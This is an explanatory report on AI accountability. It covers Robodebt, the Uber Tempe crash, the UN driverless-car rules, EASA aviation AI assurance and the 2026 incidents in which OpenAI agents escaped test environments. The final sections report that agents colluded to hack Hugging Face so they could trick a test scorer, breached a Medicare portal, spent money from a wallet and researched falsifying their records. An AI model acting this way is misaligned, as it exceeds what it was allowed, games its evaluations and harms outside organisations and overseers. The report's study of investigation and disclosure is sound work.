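Transparency would have helped most before the scheme began. By early 2017 the public knew about income averaging, and people who understood the law were already objecting to it, but they had no quick way to get a binding decision on whether the whole scheme was lawful.

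*Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (September 2026), by the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, lists the lack of effective remedies and the limits of human oversight among the weaknesses of existing protections for people affected by AI. The committee found that several regulators each cover some harms but no single body coordinates them, so some people cannot get redress. It calls for an AI bill and a new regulator, with bans on the most dangerous uses and strong sanctions for organisations whose use of AI damages human rights.

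A regulator that could suspend a government system might have stopped Robodebt in 2017, if it had been independent enough to rule against ministers and its staff had insisted on seeing all the legal advice. The committee's concern that technology companies pass liability on to less powerful users is less relevant here, because the government designed and ran Robodebt.

A law limited to AI might not have covered Robodebt. The EU AI Act treats AI systems that public authorities use to reclaim benefits as high-risk, but its recitals exclude software that only carries out rules written by people. An income-averaging scheme like Robodebt would probably fall outside the Act, so the Act would not require the public body using it to assess its effect on fundamental rights. Legislators can avoid this gap by basing the duty on the decision and its effect on the person, whatever technology the agency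 uses.

Of the Australian reforms, the requirement to attach legal advice to Cabinet proposals would have had the best chance of preventing the scheme, because the 2014 warning already existed, but officials would still have had to disclose it. The proposed audit body could have worked even if officials were not candid, provided it had access to the records. It could have compared a few hundred averaged debts with payslips to show how often the method was wrong. However, the Royal Commission's list of what this body should examine covers technical aspects, fairness, bias and ease of use, but not whether the agency has the legal power to make the decision.

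## Driverless cars and aircraft

Cars and aircraft have had safety regulators for decades, whereas no regulator had the power to stop Robodebt. In both industries, regulators increasingly want manufacturers to show that an AI system is safe before it enters service and to keep records that can explain an accident. The two industries' rules differ on the human's role. New United Nations (UN) rules allow a car to carry passengers with nobody driving or watching the road. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) began with AI that assists pilots and air traffic controllers, and is only now working out what to require of AI that nobody supervises. The EU AI Act leaves most of the detail to such sector rules.

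### The Tempe crash

Companies that test self-driving cars have usually put a safety driver behind the wheel to take over if the software fails. Uber did this in Tempe, Arizona, where one of its test cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg on the night of 18 March 2018 as she pushed a bicycle across the road away from any crossing. The car, a Volvo with Rafaela Vasquez as its safety driver, was driving itself at about 44 miles per hour.

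The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents in the United States, used the car's data to reconstruct the last seconds.

| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The radar detected Herzberg, and the software classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | The classification switched between vehicle, bicycle and "other" |
| 1.2 | The software recognised that a collision was imminent but held back any response for one second |
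| 0.2 | The car began to slow down and sounded an alarm |
| 0.02 | Vasquez took the steering wheel, which switched off the automated driving |
| 0 | The car hit Herzberg at about 39 miles per hour |

When the radar first detected Herzberg, the car was about 110 metres away and could have stopped in about 30 metres. But Uber's engineers had not designed the software to account for pedestrians away from crossings. Each time the software reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not predict that she would walk into the car's path. Uber had added the one-second delay to avoid braking hard for false alarms, and had disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's software was driving.

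Vasquez had looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving. Police found that her phone was streaming a television show, though her lawyers said she was only listening to it. The NTSB judged that an attentive driver would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe, and it named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also found that Uber had assessed risks poorly, supervised its drivers badly and done too little about their tendency to stop paying attention. A few months before the crash, the company had cut the number of people in each car from two to one. It filmed its drivers but rarely watched the recordings. Other contributing factors were Arizona's weak oversight of testing and Herzberg's crossing the road where she did while impaired by drugs.

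In March 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family on confidential terms. It also closed its testing operation in Arizona and, in 2020, sold its self-driving division.

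### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which people blame a human who had only limited control over an automated system. Blaming this person protects the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

One of the cases in Elish's 2019 article is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice had blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot had switched itself off, and the crew had stalled the aircraft. Elish argues that automation had left the pilots with little practice at flying by hand and then returned control to them at the worst moment, while public accounts concentrated on their errors. She does not deny that they made mistakes.

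The Tempe crash fits the idea only partly. Vasquez had a working brake pedal and was not watching the road, so she had more control than the term suggests. But Uber had asked her to watch for hours for a failure that rarely happens, which people do badly. It had also removed the colleague who might have kept her alert, and had designed the software to do nothing for a second while she was supposed to act. Only Vasquez received a criminal penalty, although the NTSB had also found serious faults in the company.

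### The UN rules of June 2026

The UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first global rules for automated driving on 24 June 2026. *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026) describes two versions. UN Regulation 185 is for countries where an authority must approve a vehicle before it can be sold, including EU members, Japan and South Korea, and it binds the countries that apply it. Global Technical Regulation 26 is for countries such as the United States, Canada and China, which must each decide whether and how to put it into national law.

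Regulation 185 is not yet in force and can take effect in late January 2027 at the earliest. A formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object, and the regulation fails if more than a fifth of them do. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported instead that the rules would take effect in roughly a month.

An automated driving system must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. This is a higher standard than average human driving, because crash statistics include people who were drunk, tired or texting. The rules contain few numbers to define this standard. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a co-chair of the group that drafted the rules explained that they rely less on strict pass-or-fail tests than on a safety management system, a safety case and reporting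 from the road.

A safety management system is a company's set of procedures for finding and reducing risks. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the law firm Sidley's account of the January draft, describes internal and external audits of this system, which must cover a vehicle's whole life from development to use on the road. After the Tempe crash, the NTSB had recommended that Uber finish setting up such a system.

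A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is acceptably safe for a stated use. The manufacturer must first define the conditions in which the car may drive itself, such as particular roads, speeds and weather. It then makes claims about those conditions, and one might be that the car does not hit people who cross a 45-mile-per-hour road at night away from a crossing. The argument might be that the car recognises them at 80 metres and can stop in 30 metres. The evidence could be thousands of simulated crossings, several hundred on a test track and a record of real journeys. If Uber had had to make this case in 2018, its engineers would have found it hard to overlook that the software did not expect pedestrians away from crossings.

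Manufacturers need several kinds of evidence because deaths are too rare for road tests alone to prove much. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND calculated in 2016 that driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they were no deadlier than American drivers. A large fleet can eventually drive that far, but the public is exposed to the risk in the meantime, and earlier miles count for less after a major software update.

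The value of a safety case depends on the people who review it. Under Regulation 185 an approval authority examines it, but in countries where manufacturers certify their own vehicles, possibly nobody outside the company will. Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, warned the US government that without meaningful independent evaluation a safety case could become "a documentation exercise". This happened with the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. One caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 and crashed, killing 14 people, although contractors had recently completed a safety case for the aircraft. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the safety case was full of errors and had missed the main dangers, because those involved assumed that an aircraft that had flown for decades was safe anyway.

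Sidley considers the United States unlikely to adopt the UN text as law. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), is instead updating its voluntary guidance. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, the update may include chapters on safety cases, safety management and remote assistance, and the public can comment until July 2027.

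### From a collision to the regulator

Suppose that by 2029 the United Kingdom applies the UN rules, and that year a driverless taxi in Leeds turns left at dusk and knocks down a cyclist at 12 miles per hour. The cyclist breaks a wrist, and the taxi's airbags do not inflate.

Ordinary crash recorders typically record only crashes severe enough to set off the airbags, according to *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval* (Chen and Hynd, 2025). The UN rules require a separate data recorder for automated driving, which logs the time of events such as a collision, a serious fault, an emergency manoeuvre or a handover between the software and a person. A collision also triggers more detailed recording, including the vehicle's movements and sensor information. An April 2026 correction to the draft, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), made images mandatory from seven seconds before the triggering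 event to seven seconds after.

The manufacturer must report critical events promptly and, where required, send a follow-up report within 30 days. It must also submit safety data every year. Reportable events include emergency manoeuvres, cyberattacks and driving outside the approved conditions, so the authority can learn about some problems before anyone is hurt.

The authority can then compare the record with the safety case. If the manufacturer claimed that the taxi detects cyclists at dusk from 20 metres, and the record shows that it detected this one from four metres, the claim is in doubt for every taxi with the same software. Unlike a human driver's mistake, which is weak evidence about other drivers, a software fault may exist in thousands of cars at once. In October 2026 the European Commission proposed that manufacturers also have an emergency recovery plan for failures that affect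 a whole fleet.

Near misses can provide earlier warnings. The Commission presented research that tested simple risk measures on recordings of ordinary driving that included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead ranked a crash as riskier than normal driving about 88% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Such a measure could show that a fleet is becoming less safe before injuries rise, though these results do not show how well it would work for driverless cars.

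The recorder is better at showing what the taxi did than why. Some newer cars use a single AI model for the whole task, from interpreting camera images to steering. Japan has told the UN drafting group that the decisions of these end-to-end systems are opaque and hard to reproduce, which makes it difficult to find the root cause of an accident. It proposed identifying the main problems before considering specific requirements.

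Regulators also depend on companies to report honestly. In San Francisco in October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise driverless taxi. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about six metres as it tried to pull over. Cruise left the dragging out of its first reports to NHTSA. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, NHTSA imposed a $1.5 million penalty, and the company later admitted submitting a false report and paid a $500,000 criminal fine. The car's data existed throughout, but a regulator cannot check a company's account against the data if it receives only a written summary.

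### Who answers when nobody drives

Driverless cars still have people behind them, but these people do different jobs. A British working paper, also listed by GlobalAutoRegs, sorts remote support into four kinds:

- In remote termination, someone disables the automated driving until they or somebody else with authority restores it.
- In remote fleet management, staff observe vehicles without driving them.
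- In remote assistance, staff give the car information while the software continues to drive.
- In remote driving, a person drives the car from elsewhere.

Only the last of these gives a person direct control of the steering and brakes. An assistant might tell a taxi stuck at roadworks that the lane beyond the cones is open, but the software would still decide how to drive there. The UN rules require vehicles to support remote termination, but the British paper suggests that the drafters may still need to specify what a car must do when expected remote support does not arrive. For instance, a taxi that requests help during a mobile network failure may have to get through the roadworks without it.

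Other road users have no role in this oversight and may not know that nobody is driving. Japan has proposed an external lamp that shows when the software is in control. In surveys in Japan, the United Kingdom, the United States and Germany, about 70% of respondents wanted some way to tell from outside whether software was driving.

The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets out in advance who is responsible for what. Gardner (2026), of the law firm Shoosmiths, expects the UN rules to inform the technical approval of vehicles, while the Act governs authorisation, licensing and supervision on the road. In July the government still had to write much of the secondary legislation the Act needs.

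| Who | What they answer for | Possible consequences |
|---|---|---|
| The authorised self-driving entity, usually the manufacturer or software developer | Whether the car continues to drive itself safely and legally | Fines, orders to correct faults or compensate people, loss of authorisation |
| The licensed operator of a service with no user-in-charge | Detecting and dealing with problems during journeys | Fines, loss of the licence |
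| The user-in-charge, a person in the car who can take over | Insurance, the car's condition and any driving after a handover | Prosecution, as for other drivers |

In the Leeds collision, the self-driving entity would answer to the regulator for how the taxi turned. The cyclist would not have to prove a software fault, because under a 2018 law the taxi's insurer pays first and can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. Government inspectors could also investigate the causes without assigning blame. If the company had withheld safety information or given false information, as Cruise did, it could be guilty of a crime, with heavier penalties if someone died or was seriously injured.

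This arrangement resembles the senior managers regime for British banks, because it settles the problem of many hands before anything goes wrong. If regulators approved driving software separately from the vehicle, an option the United Kingdom has raised in the UN group, carmakers could buy an approved system without repeating every assessment. But the British paper warns that legal responsibility could then become unclear and that suppliers might withhold information, much as buyers of hiring software struggle to get data from vendors.

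### Whether the new rules protect the person in the car

For a car with no user-in-charge, the moral crumple zone largely disappears from the vehicle, since a passenger in the back seat has no part in the driving, but it could reappear in the control room. If the control-room assistant answered the car at the roadworks using delayed video, with 20 other cars waiting, and a worker was hit beyond the cones, the company could be tempted to blame the assistant's answer. The Act makes this harder by giving the duty to a licensed operator, which cannot pass it to an employee.

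The risk is greater in cars that need a person to take over on request. The British Act protects a user-in-charge from prosecution for how the car drives itself, but the protection ends when the time allowed for responding to a takeover request runs out. Somebody who has been watching a film may have several seconds after the request to understand a situation that the software could not handle.

In October 2026 Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council pointed out that the UN rules do not clearly define when a handover requested by the system begins. They proposed that when the handover starts, the car stop any film it is showing and give up control gradually. If the person was still not ready when time ran out, the car would have to bring itself to a safer state, for example by stopping. These changes would make it less likely that a person legally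 becomes the driver before they are able to drive.

Precise timing in the records matters for the same reason. Vasquez took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the impact, so a recorder that stored only who was in control at that instant would have shown a human driver. The new recorder logs the time of each handover, which Chen and Hynd expect to show whether the self-driving entity or the user-in-charge is liable. In the United States, NHTSA's crash-reporting order covers late handovers by requiring the companies subject to it to report certain crashes if the automated system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before impact.

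These rules might not have helped Vasquez, because her car was a prototype. The British immunity applies only to vehicles that the government has authorised as self-driving, and Regulation 185 concerns the approval of vehicles. In Britain, a safety driver in a prototype is still legally a driver. Safety drivers have therefore gained the least from the new rules, although audits of a company's safety management during development could lead it to give them shorter shifts or a second person in the car.

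### EASA's levels of automation

Aviation regulators have known for decades that pilots who monitor automation can lose attention and skill. EASA classifies AI systems by how much they leave to the person. The descriptions below follow a paper EASA (2026) prepared for a September conference of Asian and Pacific regulators, and the examples are illustrative.

| Level | What the AI does | Example |
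|---|---|---|
| 0 | Collects or analyses information that does not feed into decisions | Software that sorts archived flight recordings |
| 1 | Assists a person who decides | A display that highlights the runway for the pilot |
| 2 | Makes decisions or acts under human oversight | Software that changes the route while the pilot can overrule it |
| 3 | Operates with limited or no human intervention in real time | A cargo drone that flies and lands by itself |

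The automation level numbers for aircraft do not match those for cars. A Level 3 car needs a person ready to take over, whereas a Level 3 aircraft may have nobody on board or watching. A rule that "Level 3 systems need a human supervisor" would therefore require quite different things of the two industries.

EASA has also decided that having a human "in the loop" is not enough. It suggests that authorities ask whether the human role is realistic in normal and abnormal conditions, and look at training, alerts and the ability to override the system. The role of Uber's safety drivers in 2017 was probably not realistic by this standard. The UN rules for cars address the same concern mainly through the design of the handover.

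On 10 November 2025 EASA published its first formal proposal for rules on trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reports that the proposal covers assurance, human factors and ethics, and that EASA planned a second proposal for 2026. The second proposal is not in the list of recent work that EASA gave the September conference. In June, however, EASA (2026) released a draft of its third concept paper, which extends its guidance to Level 3 and to other techniques such as reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error. Comments closed on 12 August.

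EASA has already applied its first two concept papers to certification projects, so manufacturers do not have to wait for final rules. It did this through special conditions, which are extra requirements for a design that the existing rules do not fully cover.

### Why tracing requirements does not work for learned models

Aviation software normally has to meet a standard called DO-178C. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026) describes what the standard requires for software whose failure could cause a catastrophic accident. Engineers must trace each system requirement through two levels of more detailed requirements to the source code and to tests. They must also be able to trace every piece of code back to a requirement, and code without one counts as a fault even if it works perfectly.

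Suppose an aircraft's software must warn the crew if the aircraft is below 500 feet with its wheels up. An engineer can point to the lines of code that compare the height with 500, the lines that check the wheels, and the tests for each combination of height and wheel position. An auditor who finds a third condition in the code can ask why it is there.

When a neural network has to find the runway in a camera image, engineers can still write the requirement, but nobody can say which of the network's millions of learned numbers, or weights, implement it, or which requirement a particular weight serves. Code coverage checks, which confirm that tests have run every line, also lose most of their value. In a simple network, every image passes through the same multiplications and additions, so one image can exercise all of the code without showing whether the network will answer correctly on the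 next.

A neural network's behaviour is hard to trace mainly because it comes from training data rather than from rules an engineer wrote. Zietsman attributes the difficulty partly to AI that can give different outputs for the same input. Language models that choose words partly at random do this, but a network with fixed weights can return the same output every time and still be impossible to trace.

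### What learning assurance adds

EASA's answer is learning assurance, a set of planned steps that should give enough confidence that engineers have found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the model will work on data it has not seen before. It keeps the ordinary requirements for the system and adds checks on how the model came to behave as it does. For the runway detector, the steps would be roughly these:

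1. Engineers define the operating conditions, such as daylight approaches to paved runways from up to three kilometres away.
2. They collect images that represent those conditions, including wet runways, low sun and snow, check the labels, and set some images aside for testing.
3. They document how they trained the model, so that someone else can examine their choices.
4. They test it on the images they set aside, and on altered ones with glare or a dirty lens.
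5. They install it on the aircraft's computer and test it again, because converting a model to run on different hardware can change its answers.
6. Somebody independent checks the data and the training, and the operator monitors the model in service.

An auditor can therefore trace the model back to its data and training decisions, but cannot trace each requirement to a line of code. If the detector failed on snowy runways, the auditor could find out whether the engineers had left snow out of the operating conditions, collected too few pictures of it or ignored bad test results.

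The evidence is statistical, which makes aviation's very demanding safety targets hard to verify. If the detector finds the runway in all of 10,000 independent test images, its true error rate could still be as high as about 0.03%, by the same calculation as for Utah's prescription renewals. For large airliners, a catastrophic failure should happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. Showing this by testing alone would take about three billion hours without such a failure, or more than 340,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft.

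Test results cannot realistically justify that much trust in any model, so designers have to limit what happens when a model is wrong. The aircraft could compare the runway the model finds with a satellite position and a conventional map, and break off the approach if these disagree. The billion-hour target then applies to the whole aircraft system, and the model contributes only part of the evidence. This is also why EASA wants the level of assurance to match how far people rely on the AI. A tool may need no separate qualification if somebody independently checks all of its output.

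Car regulators are considering whether they need something similar. The UN framework assumes that cars do not learn while driving, so manufacturers can at least test a fixed version of the software. In October 2026 the Netherlands proposed adding an AI management system that would cover data, model development, changes and monitoring. It would avoid special tests for each AI product and re-approval of every model update. This would be much more convenient for companies that update their cars every few weeks, but it would make auditing their procedures even more important.

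### Explanations for crews, engineers and investigators

EASA wants the amount of explanation to suit the situation. Its guidance distinguishes the explanations people need during a flight from those they need during development or after an accident. The runway detector is an example of this difference.

A pilot two minutes from landing needs to know whether to trust the display. A warning such as "Runway position uncertain: sun glare" would be useful, while a chart of the image regions that most influenced the model would be a distraction. The explanation has to arrive early enough for the pilot to act on it, and too many warnings could lead the crew to ignore them. Doctors who have to review a recommendation in a hurry face a similar problem, but the aviation regulator examines the system as well as expecting the user to check it.

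Engineers and certification staff have weeks, rather than seconds, to examine a runway detector, so they can use methods that would be far too slow in a cockpit. They need to know the conditions in which the detector fails, whether it relies on the runway or on something that tends to appear beside it, and how its performance changes after an update.

Accident investigators need a reliable record of the individual flight: the camera images, the detector's output and confidence, the model version, what the display showed and what the crew did. Under international aviation rules, they investigate to prevent further accidents, not to assign blame. Passengers and bereaved families usually get their explanation from the investigators' published report, which may take a year or more, much longer than a refused borrower usually waits for reasons.

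At Level 3 there may be no pilot to warn about the glare. The system would have to warn a remote supervisor and give them enough information to understand a flight they had not been following. If nobody is supervising, the system has to respond to its own uncertainty, and people can examine its reasons only afterwards. EASA's September paper does not say who would be responsible for such a decision, but lists this among the questions authorities should ask applicants.

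## AI agents that broke into outside systems in 2026

In June and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was training or testing broke into the computer systems of a government agency and another company. OpenAI needed no regulator's approval to run the agents, whereas a manufacturer needs EASA's approval before its software can be used on an airliner. No equivalent of the NTSB was responsible for investigating the break-ins. Outside researchers, state lawyers and consumer protection officials have since tried to establish who is obliged to explain them, and to whom.

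### Who knew and who was told

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, while OpenAI was measuring their hacking skills in an environment that was supposed to be isolated. OpenAI had not told them to attack anyone outside it, and they did so to get a better test result. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's technical report.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
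|---|---|
| 27 June | OpenAI's on-call staff traced an alert to a cybersecurity test and advised that stopping the test was not required |
| 5 July | Staff found that agents had compromised an internal system, and took it offline |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resumed |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that it had come under attack from an AI agent |
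| 19 July | OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI connected this activity to the attack and told Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI told the public |

Hugging Face did not know whose agents were responsible when it made its announcement, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI noticed only after the threat was over and the FBI had been alerted, according to people familiar with the investigation cited in iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. Some of its staff had seen the agents communicating with each other before the attack, but the leaders in charge of handling incidents did not yet understand what this meant.

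The Australian government waited much longer to be told of a breach. On 19 June, local time, an OpenAI agent asked to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages released to parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team reviewed past agent runs and had documented the breach by 12 August. On 10 September OpenAI emailed Services Australia, which runs Medicare and succeeded the department behind Robodebt.

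OpenAI sent the email to an inbox for security tips from the public, where staff first saw it about 36 hours later. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived. OpenAI was responsible for 83 days of the delay and the Australian government for most of the rest. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese still called the breach "fundamentally unacceptable" and complained that OpenAI had taken too long to report it, according to Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026). The government set up a taskforce and a rapid review, and plans AI safety legislation for 2027.

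### What METR could check

In August, METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, investigated the Hugging Face attack. It had no legal right to investigate, and OpenAI granted all of its access under an agreement reached on 29 July. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, another research organisation.

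The three investigators had planned two days at OpenAI, but the company invited them back twice and they spent six days there. They received about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. They also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers. METR took no payment, but it used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis.

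This was enough to show that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart had communicated with each other, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. They seem to have joined mainly to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. The agreement did not cover other important questions.

| Question | Could METR check it? |
|---|---|
| What did the agents do between 7 and 13 July, and why? | Yes, from the transcripts and messages |
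| What did agents do before and after those dates? | Mostly not, because OpenAI set the period |
| How would the main model behave in other situations? | No, because OpenAI had deactivated it and said its own researchers could not use it either |
| How far did the security breach extend? | No |
| Were OpenAI's safeguards, investigation and planned fixes adequate? | No |

METR's work was closer to an accident investigation than to an audit, because METR had seven questions to answer and no criteria that OpenAI could pass or fail. Accident investigators normally choose their own questions, but here OpenAI agreed the list and added one of the seven, about whether the design of the test had contributed to the agents' behaviour.

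OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report. Wijk and colleagues state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they say so. They also admit that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in again affected some of their judgement calls, though they stand by their findings. Even a scrupulous investigator has this problem when access depends on a company's goodwill. The NTSB did not have it when investigating Uber, because it did not need the company's invitation.

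The investigators tested whether OpenAI had given them all the transcripts. They picked 100 messages at random, searched the transcripts for the agent that wrote each one, and estimated that the transcripts covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the main message board. This was better than accepting the company's word, but OpenAI supplied both the messages and the transcripts, so the test could not rule out gaps common to both.

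The volume of material was a more basic obstacle. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. One million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, which would take about 50 hours to read. Three people reading ten hours a day for six days could have finished three or four transcripts of one million tokens each.

Wijk and colleagues therefore left much of the analysis to AI agents that ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack. The model accounted for about 5% of the activity, according to Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. These agents made mistakes and often accepted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. Wijk and colleagues did not notice the model lying to them, but are not confident that they would have noticed if it had.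 An auditor could reduce this risk by using another company's model, if the company under investigation allowed outside software to read its data.

### What companies published

OpenAI published its first set of misalignment reports on 16 September. Misalignment here means that a model ignores its instructions or does something its developer did not authorise and would not have wanted. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* described six cases and explained how the company would disclose others. There were 19 cases by 16 October, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026).

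Most of the cases date from May and June, and months passed before OpenAI found them or told the public. In one, a model found a cryptocurrency wallet that nobody had given it and spent money from it on 26 June. OpenAI discovered this in September. In another, a model downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website without permission. OpenAI rated that case critical but did not name the website, so the public could not tell which government's it was.

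The framework followed criticism over an undisclosed incident in which OpenAI's agents wrote about 18,000 posts on a disused German-language wiki. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's leaders had known for weeks and kept quiet while they dealt with the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI said it had treated the posts as another example of misalignment, not as a security incident, and that it was "past time" to define reporting standards.

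Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) examined four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had recklessly discounted evidence that the systems were real, and found no attempt to hide what they had done. The assessment did not cover a separate incident that British government testers reported.

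Both companies were fairly candid, and researchers can learn from their accounts. But each company decided what counted as an incident, when to publish it and how much to include. An outsider who reads the 19 cases cannot tell how many incidents there were in total.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI all set deadlines for reporting incidents involving the most powerful models. The code is voluntary, but it helps companies meet the AI Act's binding duty to report serious incidents without undue delay.

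| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | August 2025, for companies that signed |
| What companies report | Critical safety incidents | Critical safety incidents, defined much as in California | Serious incidents |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred | 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
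| Recipient | California's Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable emergency authority for the 24-hour report | An office in New York's financial regulator | The EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

SB 53 has the longest main deadline, but its definition of an incident matters more. Critical safety incidents include theft of model weights or loss of control over a model, if either leads to death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The attack on Hugging Face doesn't fit any of these categories.

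The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape the developer's controls or monitoring, if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that a catastrophe has become materially more likely. California could argue that the attack qualifies, because the agents researched ways to falsify their own records. OpenAI could reply that the agents were trying to fool an automatic scorer, and that METR's investigators found they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. The law may therefore not have required a report of the attack.

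The EU code fits the attack better because its categories include serious cybersecurity breaches. OpenAI identified its agents' role on 20 July, so a report would have been due by 25 July. OpenAI had already told the public by then, which the code does not require. But the AI Act's duties concern models that companies put on the EU market, and the main model in the attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. The wiki posts are even harder to classify because they caused neither a security breach nor any obvious serious harm. The Next Web points out that the code has the same gap that OpenAI complained about.

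For the Medicare breach, a 15-day deadline starting on 12 August would have expired on 27 August, two weeks before OpenAI emailed Services Australia. But a report under SB 53 would have gone to officials in California, not to Services Australia. None of the three sets of rules requires a company to notify an organisation after the company's agents break into its systems, although that organisation has the most urgent need to know and can repair the weakness. Lawmakers could fix this by adding one sentence that requires companies to notify the victim.

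Reporting deadlines run from when a company discovers or becomes aware of an incident, so shorter deadlines would not have helped with incidents that OpenAI had not yet noticed. Vehicle reporting rules depend on recordings triggered by a car's collision sensor, whereas OpenAI found the Medicare breach in a review that covered billions of agent runs. Rules that require companies to report incidents quickly therefore also need to require them to look for incidents.

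The public would not have learned much from these reports either, because California exempts them from its public records law and will publish only anonymised annual summaries, starting in 2027. Confidentiality may encourage companies to report frankly, and it keeps attackers from learning about unrepaired weaknesses. It also means that OpenAI's voluntary cases give the public more detail than the law does. However, the law gives regulators a deadline that OpenAI's framework cannot enforce.

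### California's lawsuit and the federal inquiries

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. His two main claims are that OpenAI endangered the public by developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards, which he calls a public nuisance, and that its promises about safety were deceptive (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits it made from them.

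Public nuisance is an old and broad legal doctrine that American states have also used against opioid manufacturers. It suits these events because the state does not have to show that they meet SB 53's definition of an incident. But its breadth makes the result hard to predict, and a judge may hesitate to decide how an AI laboratory should run its tests so soon after legislators passed a law on the subject.

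*California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* (Katz, 2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI's agents escaped containment more than 80 times. One published case could involve many escapes, so this figure does not show that OpenAI hid dozens of incidents. If the lawsuit reaches discovery, when each side must hand over evidence, the state could compare the number of escapes with the number of published cases, and it would have more power than METR had. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Bonta also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling state investigations.

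OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit seems to single out the company for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He pointed to OpenAI's technical and independent reports, stronger safeguards and new disclosure framework, and said the company had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office. His point about other laboratories is fair, since besides Anthropic's four incidents, Meta has confirmed that one of its models entered a real company's systems during a test (CNN, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, August 2026). But the deception claim concerns what OpenAI itself promised, so incidents at other laboratories do not answer it.

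A coalition of 15 states has also demanded transparency and accountability from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

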